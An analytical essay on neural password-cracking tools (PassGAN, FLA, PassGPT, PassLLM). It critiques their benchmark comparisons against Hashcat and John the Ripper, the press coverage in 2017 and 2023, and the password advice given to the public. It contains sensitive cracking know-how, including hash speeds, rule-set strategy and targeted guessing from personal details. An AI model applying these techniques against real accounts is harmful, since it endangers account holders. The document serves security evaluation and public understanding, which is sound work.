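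To find the extra matches, PassGAN used about 20 times as many guesses as Best64 and found half as many RockYou passwords. Best64 made about 570 guesses for each match, and PassGAN made about 22,000. The "51 percent more" matches therefore came from a much larger attack. This doesn't mean that PassGAN was a bad choice for the second stage, because any method would need more guesses per match on passwords that another tool had already failed to guess.

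The conference version describes the 320,365 matches as 51 percent of the passwords in the "new" RockYou set, meaning the 1.35 million that Best64 had missed, but they are 24 percent of those. *PassGAN and Hashcat* (Treffers, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, repeated this mistake. Treffers trained a newer implementation of PassGAN on 70 percent of RockYou and found that it matched 10.8 percent of the passwords Best64 had missed. Compared with 51 percent, this looked like a large failure to replicate, and Treffers suggested the training split, the smaller number of guesses and the software version as possible reasons.

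Most of the difference disappears when the results are compared using the right denominator and a similar budget. Treffers used about 1.1 billion unique guesses, and the revised PassGAN preprint reports that the original network had matched 11.5 percent of the leftovers at a billion. The test sets differ because Treffers kept passwords longer than ten characters, which PassGAN can't produce. Still, Treffers's 10.8 percent is close to the original result, so the thesis is better read as a successful replication at a smaller budget.

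### Weir's missing comparison

Matt Weir, who had led the 2009 work on PCFGs, replied to the first version of the PassGAN paper within weeks, on the John the Ripper mailing list. Weir (2017), in *Re*, called PassGAN's results "very poor" and pointed out that the team had shown that PassGAN plus Best64 beat Best64 alone, but had not tested Best64 with any other attack added.

The most damaging objection to the headline figure is that Best64 had run out of guesses, so adding any more could only help. The experiment shows that adding 7 billion guesses from PassGAN finds more passwords than adding none. To show that PassGAN was a good source of guesses, Hitaj and colleagues needed to add the same number from another source, such as a larger rule set or a PCFG, and compare the additional matches.

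Weir had an interest in one of the rival methods, but the method he recommended was the neural guesser from Carnegie Mellon, which he judged "much, much more effective" from reading the two papers. PassGAN's code wasn't public as far as he knew, so he couldn't test this himself. The revised preprint did test it. Its authors tried FLA as an alternative addition to Best64, with these results on RockYou:

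| Additional guesses | Added by PassGAN | Added by FLA |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 95 | 40 |
| 10⁶ | 881 | 1,183 |
| 10⁷ | 7,633 | 16,330 |
| 10⁸ | 44,490 | 117,262 |

At 100 million additional guesses, FLA added 2.6 times as many passwords as PassGAN, and the ratio on LinkedIn was the same. PassGAN also found about 20,000 passwords that FLA missed, so there was a case for using both, but FLA was the better choice for anyone adding only one. The shorter conference version leaves out these results and keeps the 51 and 73 percent figures.

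But FLA is also a neural network, and Weir's question covers ordinary methods too. Treffers provides some evidence on larger rule sets. After PassGAN had matched about 15 percent of the LinkedIn passwords, Treffers ran five rule sets separately on the rest, each with RockYou as the word list. PassGAN and Best64 together matched 27.2 percent of the passwords. PassGAN and *dive*, a much larger rule set that comes with Hashcat, together matched 59.0 percent.

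*Dive* beat the first combination even without PassGAN, matching 36.8 percent of the LinkedIn passwords in a separate run. That result is hard to reconcile with the other run, in which *dive* was tried only on the passwords PassGAN had missed, yet its matches made up 43.9 percent of the whole list. The same attack can't find fewer passwords on the full list than on part of it, so either at least one figure is wrong or the word lists differed. Both figures are well above the first combination's 27.2 percent.

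Treffers didn't match the guess budgets either, and *dive* makes far more guesses than Best64, so the thesis can't show which method is better per guess. But none of the high-performing rule attacks took more than four hours on the thesis workstation, while PassGAN took about 12 hours to train and another 12 to generate its guesses. Someone who had finished with Best64 and had a day to spare would have done better to download a larger rule set than to train PassGAN.

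Parish and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the one Weir wanted, but with FLA rather than PassGAN as the neural guesser. They attacked LinkedIn passwords first with the Identity guesser and then with different combinations of other guessers, allowing each of those 2 billion guesses. The Identity guesser, a Markov model and a variant of PCFG together cracked about 63.3 percent, while the neural guesser alone cracked 63.1 percent. The combination used about twice as many guesses but still took far less time to run. The neural guesser took nearly 20 hours to generate 300 million guesses, while the slowest guesser in the combination took 55 minutes.

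Parish and colleagues added another PCFG to the pool and then the neural guesser, which contributed about 2 more percentage points. The neural guesser was the best single method in this attack on LinkedIn, but not in the study's tests on other leaks, where a PCFG averaged 47 percent after 300 million guesses and the neural guesser averaged 41 percent. Even on LinkedIn, the pool had already found most of the passwords that the neural guesser could find. How much a method adds depends on what the other methods have already found, and Best64 had left many passwords for PassGAN to find.

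Weir also objected, less convincingly, that Hitaj and colleagues had used the SpiderLab rules for John the Ripper instead of its default rules or its "single" mode. SpiderLab was a reasonable choice, because the contest rules had far outperformed the default ones in 2015, but Hitaj and colleagues sampled the rules at random, which was a larger problem.

### The case for the comparison

Hitaj and colleagues argue that their comparison put PassGAN at a disadvantage in some ways, because the Hashcat and John the Ripper rules had been specially tuned for the data sets in the evaluation. If that is true, Best64 would do worse on an unfamiliar leak than it did here, and a network that comes close to it without tuning is more impressive than it appears from the table.

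The history of Best64 gives this limited support. Hashcat users rebuilt the rule set in an open contest from 22 to 28 March 2012 (james123, 2012, *Official Best64 Challenge Thread*). One entrant noted in the thread that the target hashes came from phpbb.com, not RockYou or LinkedIn. The LinkedIn leak became public only that June, so the contest can't have tuned the rules to it. But the rules changed afterwards. According to the notes to *nsa rules*, a practitioner's rule collection, 14 of the contest's rules had worked well on the contest's list but cracked nothing in real use, so 14 more were added to compensate. Experience with RockYou or LinkedIn could have shaped those additions.

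Like the rule-based tools, PassGAN had some tuning that could help it on the RockYou test. Hitaj and colleagues saved the network at intervals during training, counted how many RockYou test passwords each saved version matched, and stopped where the gains levelled off. Using the test passwords to decide when to stop gives a method a small advantage on that test, but the effect is probably minor here because the number of matches was barely rising by then.

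LinkedIn was a new site for PassGAN, and Hitaj and colleagues cite the modest drop in its score there as a sign that it generalises well. Its share of matches fell from 34.2 to 21.9 percent, a loss of about a third, while Best64's fell from 31.8 to 17.7 percent, a loss of nearly half. That comparison does favour PassGAN, but the PCFG lost only about a quarter of its score, so neural networks aren't the only tools that can keep most of their score on a new site.

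The LinkedIn data have a separate problem, which Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge. The site's passwords leaked as hashes, so the test list contains only those that somebody had already recovered with tools such as Hashcat and John the Ripper. This might bias the test in favour of such tools, but few passwords seem to be missing. Parish and colleagues counted 61.8 million different hashes in the leak, and the PassGAN team had plain text for 60.1 million different passwords, or about 97 percent. Even if Best64 would have missed all the others, adding them to the test would lower its score by less than one percentage point. This is a rough estimate, because the two groups may have cleaned the leak differently.

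The near-complete recovery also casts doubt on Hitaj and colleagues' assumption that the stock rules were a good representation of the best that rule-based guessing could do. Best64 matched 17.7 percent of their LinkedIn test passwords, but the list could only include passwords that people had already recovered with conventional tools. Those people had years to work, no fixed budget and many kinds of attack besides rules, so they aren't an equal-budget baseline. Still, their results show how far Best64 fell short of what practitioners could do without PassGAN.

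### Cheap guesses and saved labour

Hitaj and colleagues consider PassGAN's need for extra guesses a negligible drawback, because an attacker can generate several billion in advance, store them and reuse them against any number of leaks. They are right about storage, since seven billion passwords of at most ten characters fit in under 80 gigabytes, a small part of an ordinary hard disk.

An attacker who stores guesses must still hash them, however, and must repeat that work for every user if the hashes are salted. At the earlier example rate of 10,000 bcrypt guesses a second, Best64's 362 million guesses take about 10 hours for one hash, and PassGAN's 7 billion take about eight days. Against NTLM, the six-card machine finishes either list in under a second. The time for PassGAN's extra guesses is negligible in that case, but a larger rule set could also make billions of extra guesses in negligible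 time. If fast hashing justifies PassGAN's larger number of guesses, rule-based tools should be allowed the same number.

The labour argument is the strongest part of the defence, because it doesn't depend on PassGAN matching more passwords than rules do. Writing good rules takes skill and time. Matt (2012), who took part in the Best64 contest, described the challenge of optimising a very limited cracking session by hand. According to the notes to *nsa rules*, rules derived from statistics alone are unlikely to do much better than Hashcat's stock sets without some hand-tuning. If a network can learn from a list of passwords what experts spent years working out, matching their rules would be a considerable achievement.

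A count of matched passwords can't show how much labour the network saves. Suppose an analyst spends three weeks writing rules for passwords in a new language and matches 30 percent of them, and a network matches the same 30 percent after a weekend of unattended training. The counts are equal, although the network has saved three weeks of skilled work. They would also be equal if the analyst had downloaded a finished rule set in five minutes, in which case the network would have saved nothing. This kind of uplift has to be measured in hours of work, or in what people without the analyst's skill can achieve in a fixed time.

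For English-language passwords in 2017, experts had already developed Hashcat's stock rules and released them for free, so new users could benefit without repeating that work. PassGAN also took some skill to run. Treffers couldn't get the original implementation working, switched to a newer one, and had to reduce the training set because the workstation froze.

The saving could be larger for a language or a type of site for which nobody has written good rules. Hitaj and colleagues didn't test that, since both their leaks came from English-language services with well-studied passwords. Treffers suggests future research on other languages, but notes that it may be harder because leaks from sites in those languages are usually smaller, which gives a network less to learn from.

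## How PassGAN was reported in 2017 and 2023

In the conclusion to the first version of their paper, Hitaj and colleagues wrote that both of the Hashcat rule sets they tried had outperformed PassGAN. On the RockYou accounts set aside for testing, one of those rule sets, Best64, guessed 76.8 percent of the passwords and PassGAN guessed 46.9 percent, even though PassGAN made slightly more unique guesses. On LinkedIn passwords, Best64 matched 22.9 percent and PassGAN 11.5 percent. PassGAN beat John the Ripper, run with the SpiderLab rules, by about two to one.

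Within weeks, news sites were telling readers that PassGAN had beaten both tools, and the researchers' own statements had encouraged this.

### The 2017 coverage

Three of the four researchers worked at Stevens Institute of Technology. In the university's news story *These Powerful New Password Crackers Challenge Our Notions of 'Secure'*, their leader, Giuseppe Ateniese, said that AI had "a clear edge in this type of task" and that PassGAN was more likely than existing tools to crack passwords that had not yet leaked. The paper included a close test of the second claim, which counted only test passwords that weren't in the training data. Best64 matched 31.8 percent of them and PassGAN matched 17.3 percent.

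Paolo Gasti, the fourth researcher, said in the New York Institute of Technology's *Q&A with Paolo Gasti* (2017) that PassGAN had guessed about half of the new passwords it was tested on, and that password security was "actually worse" than people had thought. But Best64 alone had guessed 76.8 percent of the same passwords. Adding all of PassGAN's guesses raised the total to only 78.8 percent, so the experiment gave people very little new reason to distrust their passwords.

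Gasti made the stronger argument in Threatpost's *Deep-Learning PassGAN Tool Improves Password Guessing*, which was that PassGAN saves labour because it could train on each new leak for a day, a week or a month. Threatpost's summary line said that PassGAN significantly improved on Hashcat and John the Ripper, but the article itself repeated the paper's more careful claim that it was "competitive" with Hashcat's rules.

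Other reporters made outright mistakes. Manning, in *Researchers Show How A.I. Is the End of Passwords*, wrote that PassGAN was significantly stronger than either older tool on the LinkedIn passwords, but it had matched only half as many of them as Best64. The trade site Dark Reading correctly reported that PassGAN had matched 47 percent of the test passwords, but then said this meant 47 percent of PassGAN's guesses would have worked. Only 833,434 of PassGAN's 529 million unique guesses, or about 0.16 percent, matched a test password, so Dark Reading overstated the success rate of a guess by a factor of roughly 300.

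None of these three news articles quoted anyone outside the research team. Weir was criticising the comparison on the John the Ripper mailing list and could have told the reporters how weak it was.

### The 2023 figures

On 7 April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the website Home Security Heroes published its own test of PassGAN on 15.68 million passwords from the RockYou leak, each between 4 and 18 characters long. According to ExtremeTech's *AI Can Now Crack Most Passwords in Less Than a Minute* (2023), PassGAN cracked 51 percent of them within a minute, 65 percent within an hour, 71 percent within a day and 81 percent within a month. Home Security Heroes also published a table of cracking times for passwords of different lengths and types, which VPNOverview reproduced. In that table, a seven-character password with every type of character takes six minutes to crack.

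ExtremeTech called Home Security Heroes a cybersecurity firm. TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Instantly Crack Simple Passwords With AI* more accurately described it as a home security information and reviews website. 9to5Mac's *Terrifying study shows how fast AI can crack your passwords* presented the nearly six-year-old PassGAN as a new password cracker that used the latest AI.

The 2023 news accounts of the study gave no result for any non-AI tool on the same passwords. RockYou contains many short, simple passwords that any competent tool cracks quickly, so cracking a high percentage in the first minute is little evidence of PassGAN's ability. In 2017, reporters could at least have found the baseline in the paper.

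The accounts also didn't state the hash function or the hardware, and a cracking time means almost nothing without them. *Are Your Passwords in the Green in 2023?* (2023), by the security firm Hive Systems, lists the speed of a single RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, as 164 billion guesses a second against MD5 and 184,000 against bcrypt. At those speeds, trying every seven-character password takes about seven minutes for MD5 and about 12 years for bcrypt.

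It is also unclear whether Home Security Heroes tested PassGAN on passwords it hadn't trained on. ExtremeTech reported that the site gave PassGAN the 15.68 million passwords and that PassGAN then cracked 51 percent "of those passwords". Tom's Guide's *PassGAN AI can crack your passwords in seconds* reported that PassGAN trained on RockYou and then tried to guess "sample passwords", without explaining where the samples came from. If they came from the training list, trying every password on that list would crack all of them. Hive Systems' card would get through all 15.68 million against MD5 in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

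Little had been published about the method, so the experts TechNewsWorld interviewed had to guess how it worked. One said the AI predicted likely characters from what it had learned, and another thought it used something like precomputed tables of hashes. Roger Grimes, of the security-training company KnowBe4, said nobody had shown him a definitive test in which AI cracked passwords faster than traditional methods.

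### Any seven-character password

Tom's Guide repeated the six-minute figure as a claim about any seven-character password, writing "any" twice for emphasis. A simple calculation shows that this claim can't be about learning.

A standard keyboard produces 95 different characters, counting the space, so there are 95⁷, or about 7 × 10¹³, possible seven-character passwords. Some of them are random strings that don't resemble anything in a leak. A method that is certain to find any of these passwords within six minutes must be able to try all of them in that time:

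7 × 10¹³ guesses ÷ 360 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹ guesses a second

That is close to the speed of Hive Systems' single gaming card against MD5. The card needs no neural network because it tries every combination in turn, which is called *exhaustive search* or brute force. A neural guesser learns which passwords to try first. This helps with passwords that resemble other people's, but it can't shorten a search that has to cover every combination. Grimes likewise told TechNewsWorld that AI has no advantage against truly random passwords.

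PassGAN would be a very poor way to run such a search. Gasti said in 2017 that it had taken several days to generate 10 billion guesses. Suppose some of that time was spent on training and generating the guesses took only one day. Generating 7 × 10¹³ guesses at that rate would take 7,000 days, or about 19 years, and would still miss many passwords because PassGAN often repeats guesses. To finish in six minutes, Home Security Heroes would have needed a version more than a million times as fast.

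The rest of the table follows the same pattern. For digit-only passwords, the listed time goes from 3 minutes at 13 digits to 36 minutes at 14, 5 hours at 15 and 2 days at 16. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible passwords by ten and the listed time by about ten. The longest times run to quintillions of years, so they can only have come from a formula. The original PassGAN couldn't produce passwords longer than ten characters, so Home Security Heroes had either changed it or calculated the times for longer passwords without it.

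The times in the Home Security Heroes table were also unimpressive for brute force. Bryan and Heywood (2017), who built cracking machines for IBM's security testers, wrote in October 2017, while reporters were still covering the first PassGAN paper, that they could try every seven-character password against NTLM hashes in about three minutes. The Home Security Heroes table lists seven hours for eight-character passwords that use every character type. SecurityInfoWatch's *New research from Hive Systems finds any 8-character password can be cracked* had earlier reported that ordinary brute force could crack such passwords in under an hour. Different hardware may explain the difference, but nobody could check because Home Security Heroes' hardware was unknown.

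### Gosney's assessment

In the best-known rebuttal, published by Ars Technica in April 2023, security editor Dan Goodin called PassGAN "mostly hype". He had asked Jeremi Gosney, a senior principal engineer at Yahoo, about the study. According to Tom's Guide, Gosney found the results "neither impressive nor exciting" and said conventional tools could crack 80 percent of passwords like those in RockYou within a few hours. PassGAN had cracked 71 percent after a day and needed up to a month to reach 81 percent.

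Gosney's figure is an experienced practitioner's estimate, not a controlled comparison. Tom's Guide didn't mention which hash function or hardware he had in mind, so the estimate has some of the same gaps as the study. But the estimate fits the earlier evidence, including the near-complete recovery of the LinkedIn leak with conventional tools. It was up to Home Security Heroes to show that AI had made a difference, and the site could have tested this by running Hashcat on the same passwords and the same machine.

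### Bad advice to the public

Some of the advice that came with the 2023 story was sound. Using longer passwords, a password manager or two-factor authentication made readers safer, whether or not PassGAN was a threat.

The advice to change passwords regularly was worse. ExtremeTech repeated Home Security Heroes' recommendation and said that an AI wouldn't have time to crack important passwords if they were changed every few months. 9to5Mac also told readers to update their passwords regularly. By the study's own figures, this would seldom help. A change every three months usually comes too late for a password that can be cracked within a minute or a day, and a password that would last 30,000 years doesn't need changing. People also tend to make only small changes to an old password, as Gasti had mentioned in 2017, and rule-based tools are designed to guess these.

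The news stories recommended regular password changes as a defence against AI, but US government guidance from NIST had already stopped asking services to enforce them. According to ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, the guidelines in force in 2023 did not require a change unless there was evidence that someone had compromised the password. The current version, NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, forbids services from requiring periodic changes, though they must still force a change after a compromise. These rules apply only to services, so people who chose to change their passwords regularly did not violate them.

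Home Security Heroes also offered a form in which visitors could test their own passwords. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, published an article whose author had examined the form's code. It considered only the length of a password and the types of character in it, so it had no way to recognise a common password. The length thresholds that the author worked out from the code agree with the published table, which makes it possible to estimate how the form would have rated some well-known weak passwords:

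| Password | Time according to the table | Result with conventional tools |
|---|---|---|
| P@ssw0rd! | 2 weeks | John the Ripper's 801st guess in the 2015 test |
| Winter2010 | 6 months | Likely to fall within about a day |
| Passw0rd!2012 | 2 million years | Likely to fall within about a day |

The last two examples come from Bryan and Heywood, who used them to show what the rules from KoreLogic's 2010 contest could do. The form would have reassured someone who typed in "Passw0rd!2012" about a password that practitioners had been able to crack without AI for over a decade. It probably harmed some users, but there is no record of how many kept a weak password because of it or whether anyone lost an account as a result.

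Home Security Heroes does not appear to have replied to Gosney or corrected its article. Later, under the name Security Hero, it promoted a video about the study and said that more than 500 outlets had covered the story. The company also disclosed in the video's description that it might earn a commission when viewers bought products through its links.

The figures continued to circulate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes ExtremeTech's article. Rowe's *AI Can Probably Guess Your Password Within Seconds* still included the 51 percent and six-minute figures after an update in January 2025.

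## Neural guessers on a common benchmark

PassGAN got most of the publicity, but FLA, the recurrent network from Carnegie Mellon that came out a year earlier, was a better guesser. Weir preferred it to PassGAN, and it improved on carefully chosen older tools. It was still ahead in 2025, when researchers ran the same tests on six neural guessers. Its lead varied widely with the number of guesses, and its lead over the rule-based tools also depended on how the researchers truncated their output.

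### A network built to measure password strength

In *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (2016), Melicher, Ur and colleagues wanted to build a better password meter. Most meters that websites show people choosing a password only counted characters and character types. A more accurate meter would work out how many guesses a good attacker needs, but the programs that could calculate this took up hundreds of megabytes or more and ran for hours or days. They couldn't always be run on a company's server instead, because some passwords, such as one for an encrypted disk, should never leave the user's machine.

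FLA bases each prediction on up to ten previous characters, while the best Markov models usually use five. The full network takes 60 megabytes, compared with 1.1 gigabytes for the group's Markov model and 4.7 gigabytes for its PCFG. A smaller version compresses to a few hundred kilobytes, so it can run in a web page.

Melicher and colleagues were in the group that had organised the test against KoreLogic, and they reused most of that test's materials. They trained FLA on the same leaked passwords and tested it on almost the same four sets of study passwords, plus 30,000 from the 000webhost leak. They compared it with an improved PCFG, a Markov model with the settings that had worked best in earlier research, John the Ripper with the SpiderLabs rules, and Hashcat with Best64 and gen2.

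FLA matched or beat the best of the other methods up to about 10¹⁰ guesses and beat them all after that. It guessed 70 percent of the Complex passwords within 10¹⁵ guesses, compared with 57 percent for the next best method. The one exception came when the group trained every method on a larger collection of leaks: all of them did worse on the 000webhost passwords, and FLA fell behind some of the others.

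Hashcat was the weakest part of the comparison because the group used the rule sets that come with the program instead of an expert's rules, as it had in 2015. But better rules probably wouldn't have made Hashcat match FLA, since with the expert's rules it had cracked only about 30 percent of nearly the same Complex passwords. KoreLogic's analysts had cracked 44 percent with a tenth of FLA's budget and were improving quickly towards the end, so FLA had beaten the ordinary tools but hadn't clearly beaten the professionals.

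The tuning was also somewhat uneven. Melicher and colleagues mostly kept settings from earlier work for the competing methods, but they chose some of the network's training methods by trying them on the test passwords. Most of these choices made little difference. The largest reported gain came from training on all passwords and then retraining part of the network on long ones, which raised the share of 16-character passwords cracked within 10¹⁵ guesses from 15 to 22 percent.

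### Guesses that nobody made

The 70 percent is an estimate of what FLA would guess with 10¹⁵ guesses, a number it never actually made. The group's unoptimised program needed about 16 days on a gaming graphics card to list 10¹⁰ passwords, so 10¹⁵ would have taken more than 4,000 years at that speed.

The estimate uses a sampling method that Dell'Amico and Filippone had published. A guesser that tries passwords in order of probability reaches password x only after every password it considers more likely, so the guess number of x is roughly the number of those passwords. To estimate that number, the method draws n random passwords from the model and adds up

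1 ÷ (n × p(s))

for each drawn password s that has a higher probability than x. With a million draws, a password with probability one in a billion will turn up about once in a thousand such experiments. Whenever one does turn up, it therefore counts as a thousand passwords. Melicher and colleagues drew at least a million passwords for each model, and the 95 percent margin of error was typically under 10 percent of the guess number. They estimated the PCFG and Markov results in the same way, but ran the rule-based tools in full, which gave between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ guesses.

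This is a sensible way to measure a password meter, which only has to estimate how far down the list a password comes. The group compared its small network with zxcvbn, Dropbox's meter, after adjusting the network so that both made about the same number of safe errors (rating a password as weaker than it was). The network then made fewer unsafe errors than zxcvbn, 164 against 270 on the Basic passwords and 115 against 231 on the Complex ones. It had a small advantage, because the correct answers came from a pool of guessers that included its larger version.

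The estimate is less useful for judging what FLA added for an attacker in 2016. FLA took a clear lead at about 10¹⁰ guesses, but it also became impractical to run at about that point. The six-card machine from 2015 could test that many guesses against NTLM hashes in one second, but FLA would have needed 16 days to produce the next batch.

### Six models and eight leaks

Papers on new guessers usually use different test passwords, length limits and competing guessers, so their success rates are hard to compare. In 2025 Corrias and colleagues published MAYA, a benchmark that applies the same data preparation and tests to every model. They reimplemented or adapted six neural guessers and ran them on eight password leaks from 2009 to 2016, including Russian, Chinese and Italian ones. The experiments took more than 15,000 hours of computing.

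The six include FLA and PassGAN. PLR-GAN is a more stable version of PassGAN, and PassFlow is a network that learns a reversible mapping between passwords and random numbers. VGPT2 and PassGPT both build on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After 500 million guesses at passwords of up to 12 characters, with each model trained on other passwords from the same leak, the scores on five of the leaks were:

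| Model | RockYou | Mail.ru | Taobao | LinkedIn | 000webhost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLA | 60.47% | 54.95% | 45.53% | 36.37% | 32.28% |
| PassGPT | 48.85% | 40.35% | 30.80% | 28.58% | 20.24% |
| PLR-GAN | 19.65% | 21.30% | 16.82% | 8.44% | 5.22% |
| PassFlow | 18.46% | 23.24% | 18.49% | 7.10% | 2.69% |
| VGPT2 | 17.90% | 16.90% | 12.56% | 6.56% | 2.59% |
| PassGAN | 12.36% | 16.16% | 12.11% | 3.99% | 2.63% |

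FLA, the oldest model, matched the most passwords on every leak in the table, including about five times as many RockYou passwords as PassGAN. The newer GAN might have done somewhat better with more training. Its developers had trained it for up to 4 million rounds, but Corrias and colleagues stopped at 400,000 because they said further training was bringing diminishing returns.

FLA and PassGPT, which both build passwords one character at a time, were the only models to find a useful number of complicated passwords. Among passwords with three types of character, FLA matched 14 percent and PassGPT 11 percent, while no other model reached half a percent. PassGPT was slightly better than FLA on passwords of 11 or 12 characters.

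Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj (2023) reported that their model, PassGPT, guessed twice as many unseen passwords as methods based on GANs. The benchmark supports this, since on RockYou PassGPT matched two and a half times as many passwords as the better of the two GANs. But the GANs were a weak baseline. Corrias and colleagues concluded that PassGAN, PLR-GAN and PassFlow struggled to perform as well as traditional tools.

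The benchmark included four traditional tools: Hashcat, John the Ripper, a PCFG and OMEN, which is a fast Markov guesser. On the two smallest leaks, from Ashley Madison and the Italian mail service Libero, Hashcat beat every neural model except FLA. On LinkedIn and 000webhost, the two hardest leaks, the PCFG finished within a few percentage points of FLA and ahead of PassGPT. The benchmark paper says that PassGPT "generally surpasses" the older tools, but on at least four of the eight leaks, at least one of them beat it. The evidence that FLA improved on the older tools is much stronger.

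The Libero result is also relevant to the argument in the PassGAN paper that networks save the work of writing rules for each new language. Hashcat's rules did well on Italian passwords, though nobody wrote Italian rules for the benchmark. Adding a digit or capitalising the first letter works in many languages, so a list of local words may be most of what a rule-based tool needs. But Libero is one fairly small leak, and Chinese or Russian passwords might be a harder test for rules written with English in mind.

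Neural networks also need training data that resembles the passwords they target. FLA matched 19 percent of Taobao passwords when Corrias and colleagues trained it on RockYou, compared with 46 percent when they trained it on Taobao. PassGPT lost even more of its score when it was trained on one language and tested on another, and on average it fell behind PassFlow. These transfer tests covered only neural models, so they don't show whether a PCFG or a set of rules would have done better.

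### How the benchmark cut the older tools short

On the larger leaks Hashcat fell behind, and John the Ripper did worse still. At least part of this decline came from the way Corrias and colleagues kept each tool within the budget, as they acknowledge. All the tools could make 500 million guesses, but the guesses came from very different parts of their output:

| Method | Guesses that counted |
|---|---|
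| FLA | The most probable ones, after sorting |
| PassGAN and PassGPT | Random draws, including repeats |
| Hashcat | The first ones it produced |
| John the Ripper | A random sample of everything it produced |

Hashcat applied every rule to the first word on its list, then every rule to the second, and so on. Suppose a rule set has 10,000 rules. Then 500 million guesses cover only the first 50,000 words, which is a sixth of a 300,000-word list but half a percent of a 10-million-word list. A larger leak gives FLA more training data, but Hashcat runs out of guesses before it can finish the longer list.

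John the Ripper works the other way round, applying one rule to the whole list before it starts on the next. Its rules weren't in any useful order, so Corrias and colleagues took a random sample of its output instead of its first guesses. Suppose a full run would make 50 billion different guesses and match 40 percent of the test passwords. A sample of 500 million is one percent of those guesses, so it should match about 0.4 percent of the passwords. If the full run were longer, a sample of the same size would match even fewer. The PassGAN team had sampled the SpiderLab rules in the same way.

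Someone with only 500 million guesses would instead use either tool with a small rule set that could finish, and put the most common words first. In the PassGAN experiments, Best64 got through the whole RockYou training list in about 362 million unique guesses, well within MAYA's budget. It might not have beaten FLA, but it would have represented rule-based guessing on large leaks more fairly than a big rule set that stopped after a small part of the list.

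PassGAN was at a disadvantage too, because only 55 percent of its output was unique. But that is a real weakness of PassGAN, which came with no better way to order its guesses, while better orderings were available for the rule-based tools. The comparison with the PCFG is much more informative, because a PCFG produces its likeliest guesses first, so stopping it early does not particularly hurt it. FLA stayed ahead of the PCFG, but often not by much.

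Corrias and colleagues also suggest that traditional tools have probably reached their performance ceiling. A test that stops at 500 million guesses can't establish this. In the 2015 test, the rule-based tools cracked most of their Complex passwords only after a billion guesses. The neural models hadn't levelled off either, as going from 250 to 500 million guesses raised FLA's matches by 13 percent and PassGPT's by 21 percent.

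### When 500 million guesses is the right budget

At the speeds reported in 2015, the six-card machine would test 500 million guesses against an NTLM hash in a twentieth of a second. The same guesses would take about 14 hours for each salted bcrypt hash at the earlier illustrative rate of 10,000 guesses a second.

For bcrypt, then, MAYA's budget is realistic and may even be generous. A thief attacking a thousand accounts with that machine for a month could make only about 26 million guesses at each. The early part of the guess curve therefore matters most, and FLA is very good there. It needed fewer than 10 million guesses to outperform every other neural model except PassGPT. The time it takes to generate guesses hardly matters, because the thief can make one list and try it on all thousand accounts.

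The gain over the best older method is smaller than the gain over Hashcat, though. On six of the eight leaks, the PCFG nearly matched FLA early on but fell behind later, and on the other two it was close at the end. An attacker limited to a few million guesses per account would have cracked almost as many passwords with the PCFG, a method from 2009, as with FLA.

A budget of 500 million guesses is far too small for NTLM or MD5. At its 2016 speed, FLA would take about 19 hours to generate that many. In that time the six-card machine could make about 7 × 10¹⁴ guesses with Hashcat, more than a million times the budget. Newer hardware and better code have surely made FLA faster since then, but they have also made Hashcat faster. A comparison at 500 million guesses is little help to this attacker in choosing a tool. The attacker would probably run Hashcat first and try a neural guesser on the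 passwords it failed to crack.

MAYA doesn't measure how much a neural guesser would add at that point. Corrias and colleagues pooled their models and found that adding PassGPT to FLA helped more than adding the other four together. On 000webhost and Mail.ru, all six models together found only about one percentage point more than FLA alone. But the pool contained no PCFG and no rules. Weir's question about PassGAN, whether it adds more than another ordinary attack would, remains open for most of these models.

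### Language models without password training

*When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose language models, whose training text includes a great deal about how people choose passwords, can guess them well without special training. The study invented 20,000 people, each with a name, birthdate, hobbies and other details, and prompted three models for ten likely passwords per person. The best model, TinyLlama, guessed correctly for 1.34 percent of the people, while five traditional methods guessed correctly for between 17 and 31 percent.

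The 1.34 percent came from lenient scoring that ignored capital letters and symbols. When guesses had to match the passwords exactly, none of the models guessed any correctly.

The gap is large, but the experiment is weak evidence about language models in general. All three models had at most about a billion parameters, so the result can't be extended to the large commercial models of 2026. The people and their passwords were also artificial. If a program makes up passwords by joining a name to a year, a rule that does the same will guess them very well, whether or not real people choose passwords that way. The paper also gives two different scores for the rule-based method, 21.9 percent in a table and 33.07 percent in the text. Rehman and colleagues suggest that training on leaked passwords might close some of the gap.

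In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Zou, An and Wang trained their system, PassLLM, on password leaks. PassLLM adapts open models such as Llama and Mistral to passwords. They tested it on 11 datasets in both *trawling* and *targeted* attacks. A trawling attacker knows nothing about individual users and tries the same guesses on everyone, while a targeted attacker knows something about each person, such as a birthdate or an old password.

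PassLLM's success rate in trawling was generally 3 to 17 percent higher than the best earlier method's. In targeted guessing with personal information, the gain was 15 to 46 percent, and PassLLM guessed the passwords of 13 to 32 percent of ordinary users within 100 tries. When the attacker knew only one of the user's other passwords, the gain was 6 to 14 percent.

Zou and colleagues compared PassLLM with the leading method for each kind of attack, which is a much stronger test than comparing it with a GAN. The targeted results also avoid the difficulty with budgets, because a neural network's lower speed matters much less when an attacker has only 100 tries than it does against NTLM. A language model seems most likely to provide real uplift in this setting, although the size of the gain depends on how well the researchers set up the earlier methods.

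### Weak settings on the neural side

Poor configuration can make a neural guesser look worse than it is, too. In *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026) changed only the written instruction given to PassLLM, and its success rate on a set of RockYou passwords rose from 2.02 to 8.48 percent. PassLLM's developers had reported that the wording made almost no difference. If the new result holds up, a comparison that used the original instruction could have understated PassLLM's ability.

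The 8.48 percent figure is probably somewhat too high, because Mazin and colleagues chose the best instruction using the same passwords they used for the final result. They also compared PassLLM only with itself, so a fourfold improvement over a poor instruction doesn't show whether the model beats a PCFG with the same number of guesses.

*PassGPT+* starts from a GPT-2 that has already learned from ordinary web text, where PassGPT learned from passwords alone. It does include a rule-based comparison, with these results on RockYou:

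| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 10⁵ | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 10⁶ | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10⁷ | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
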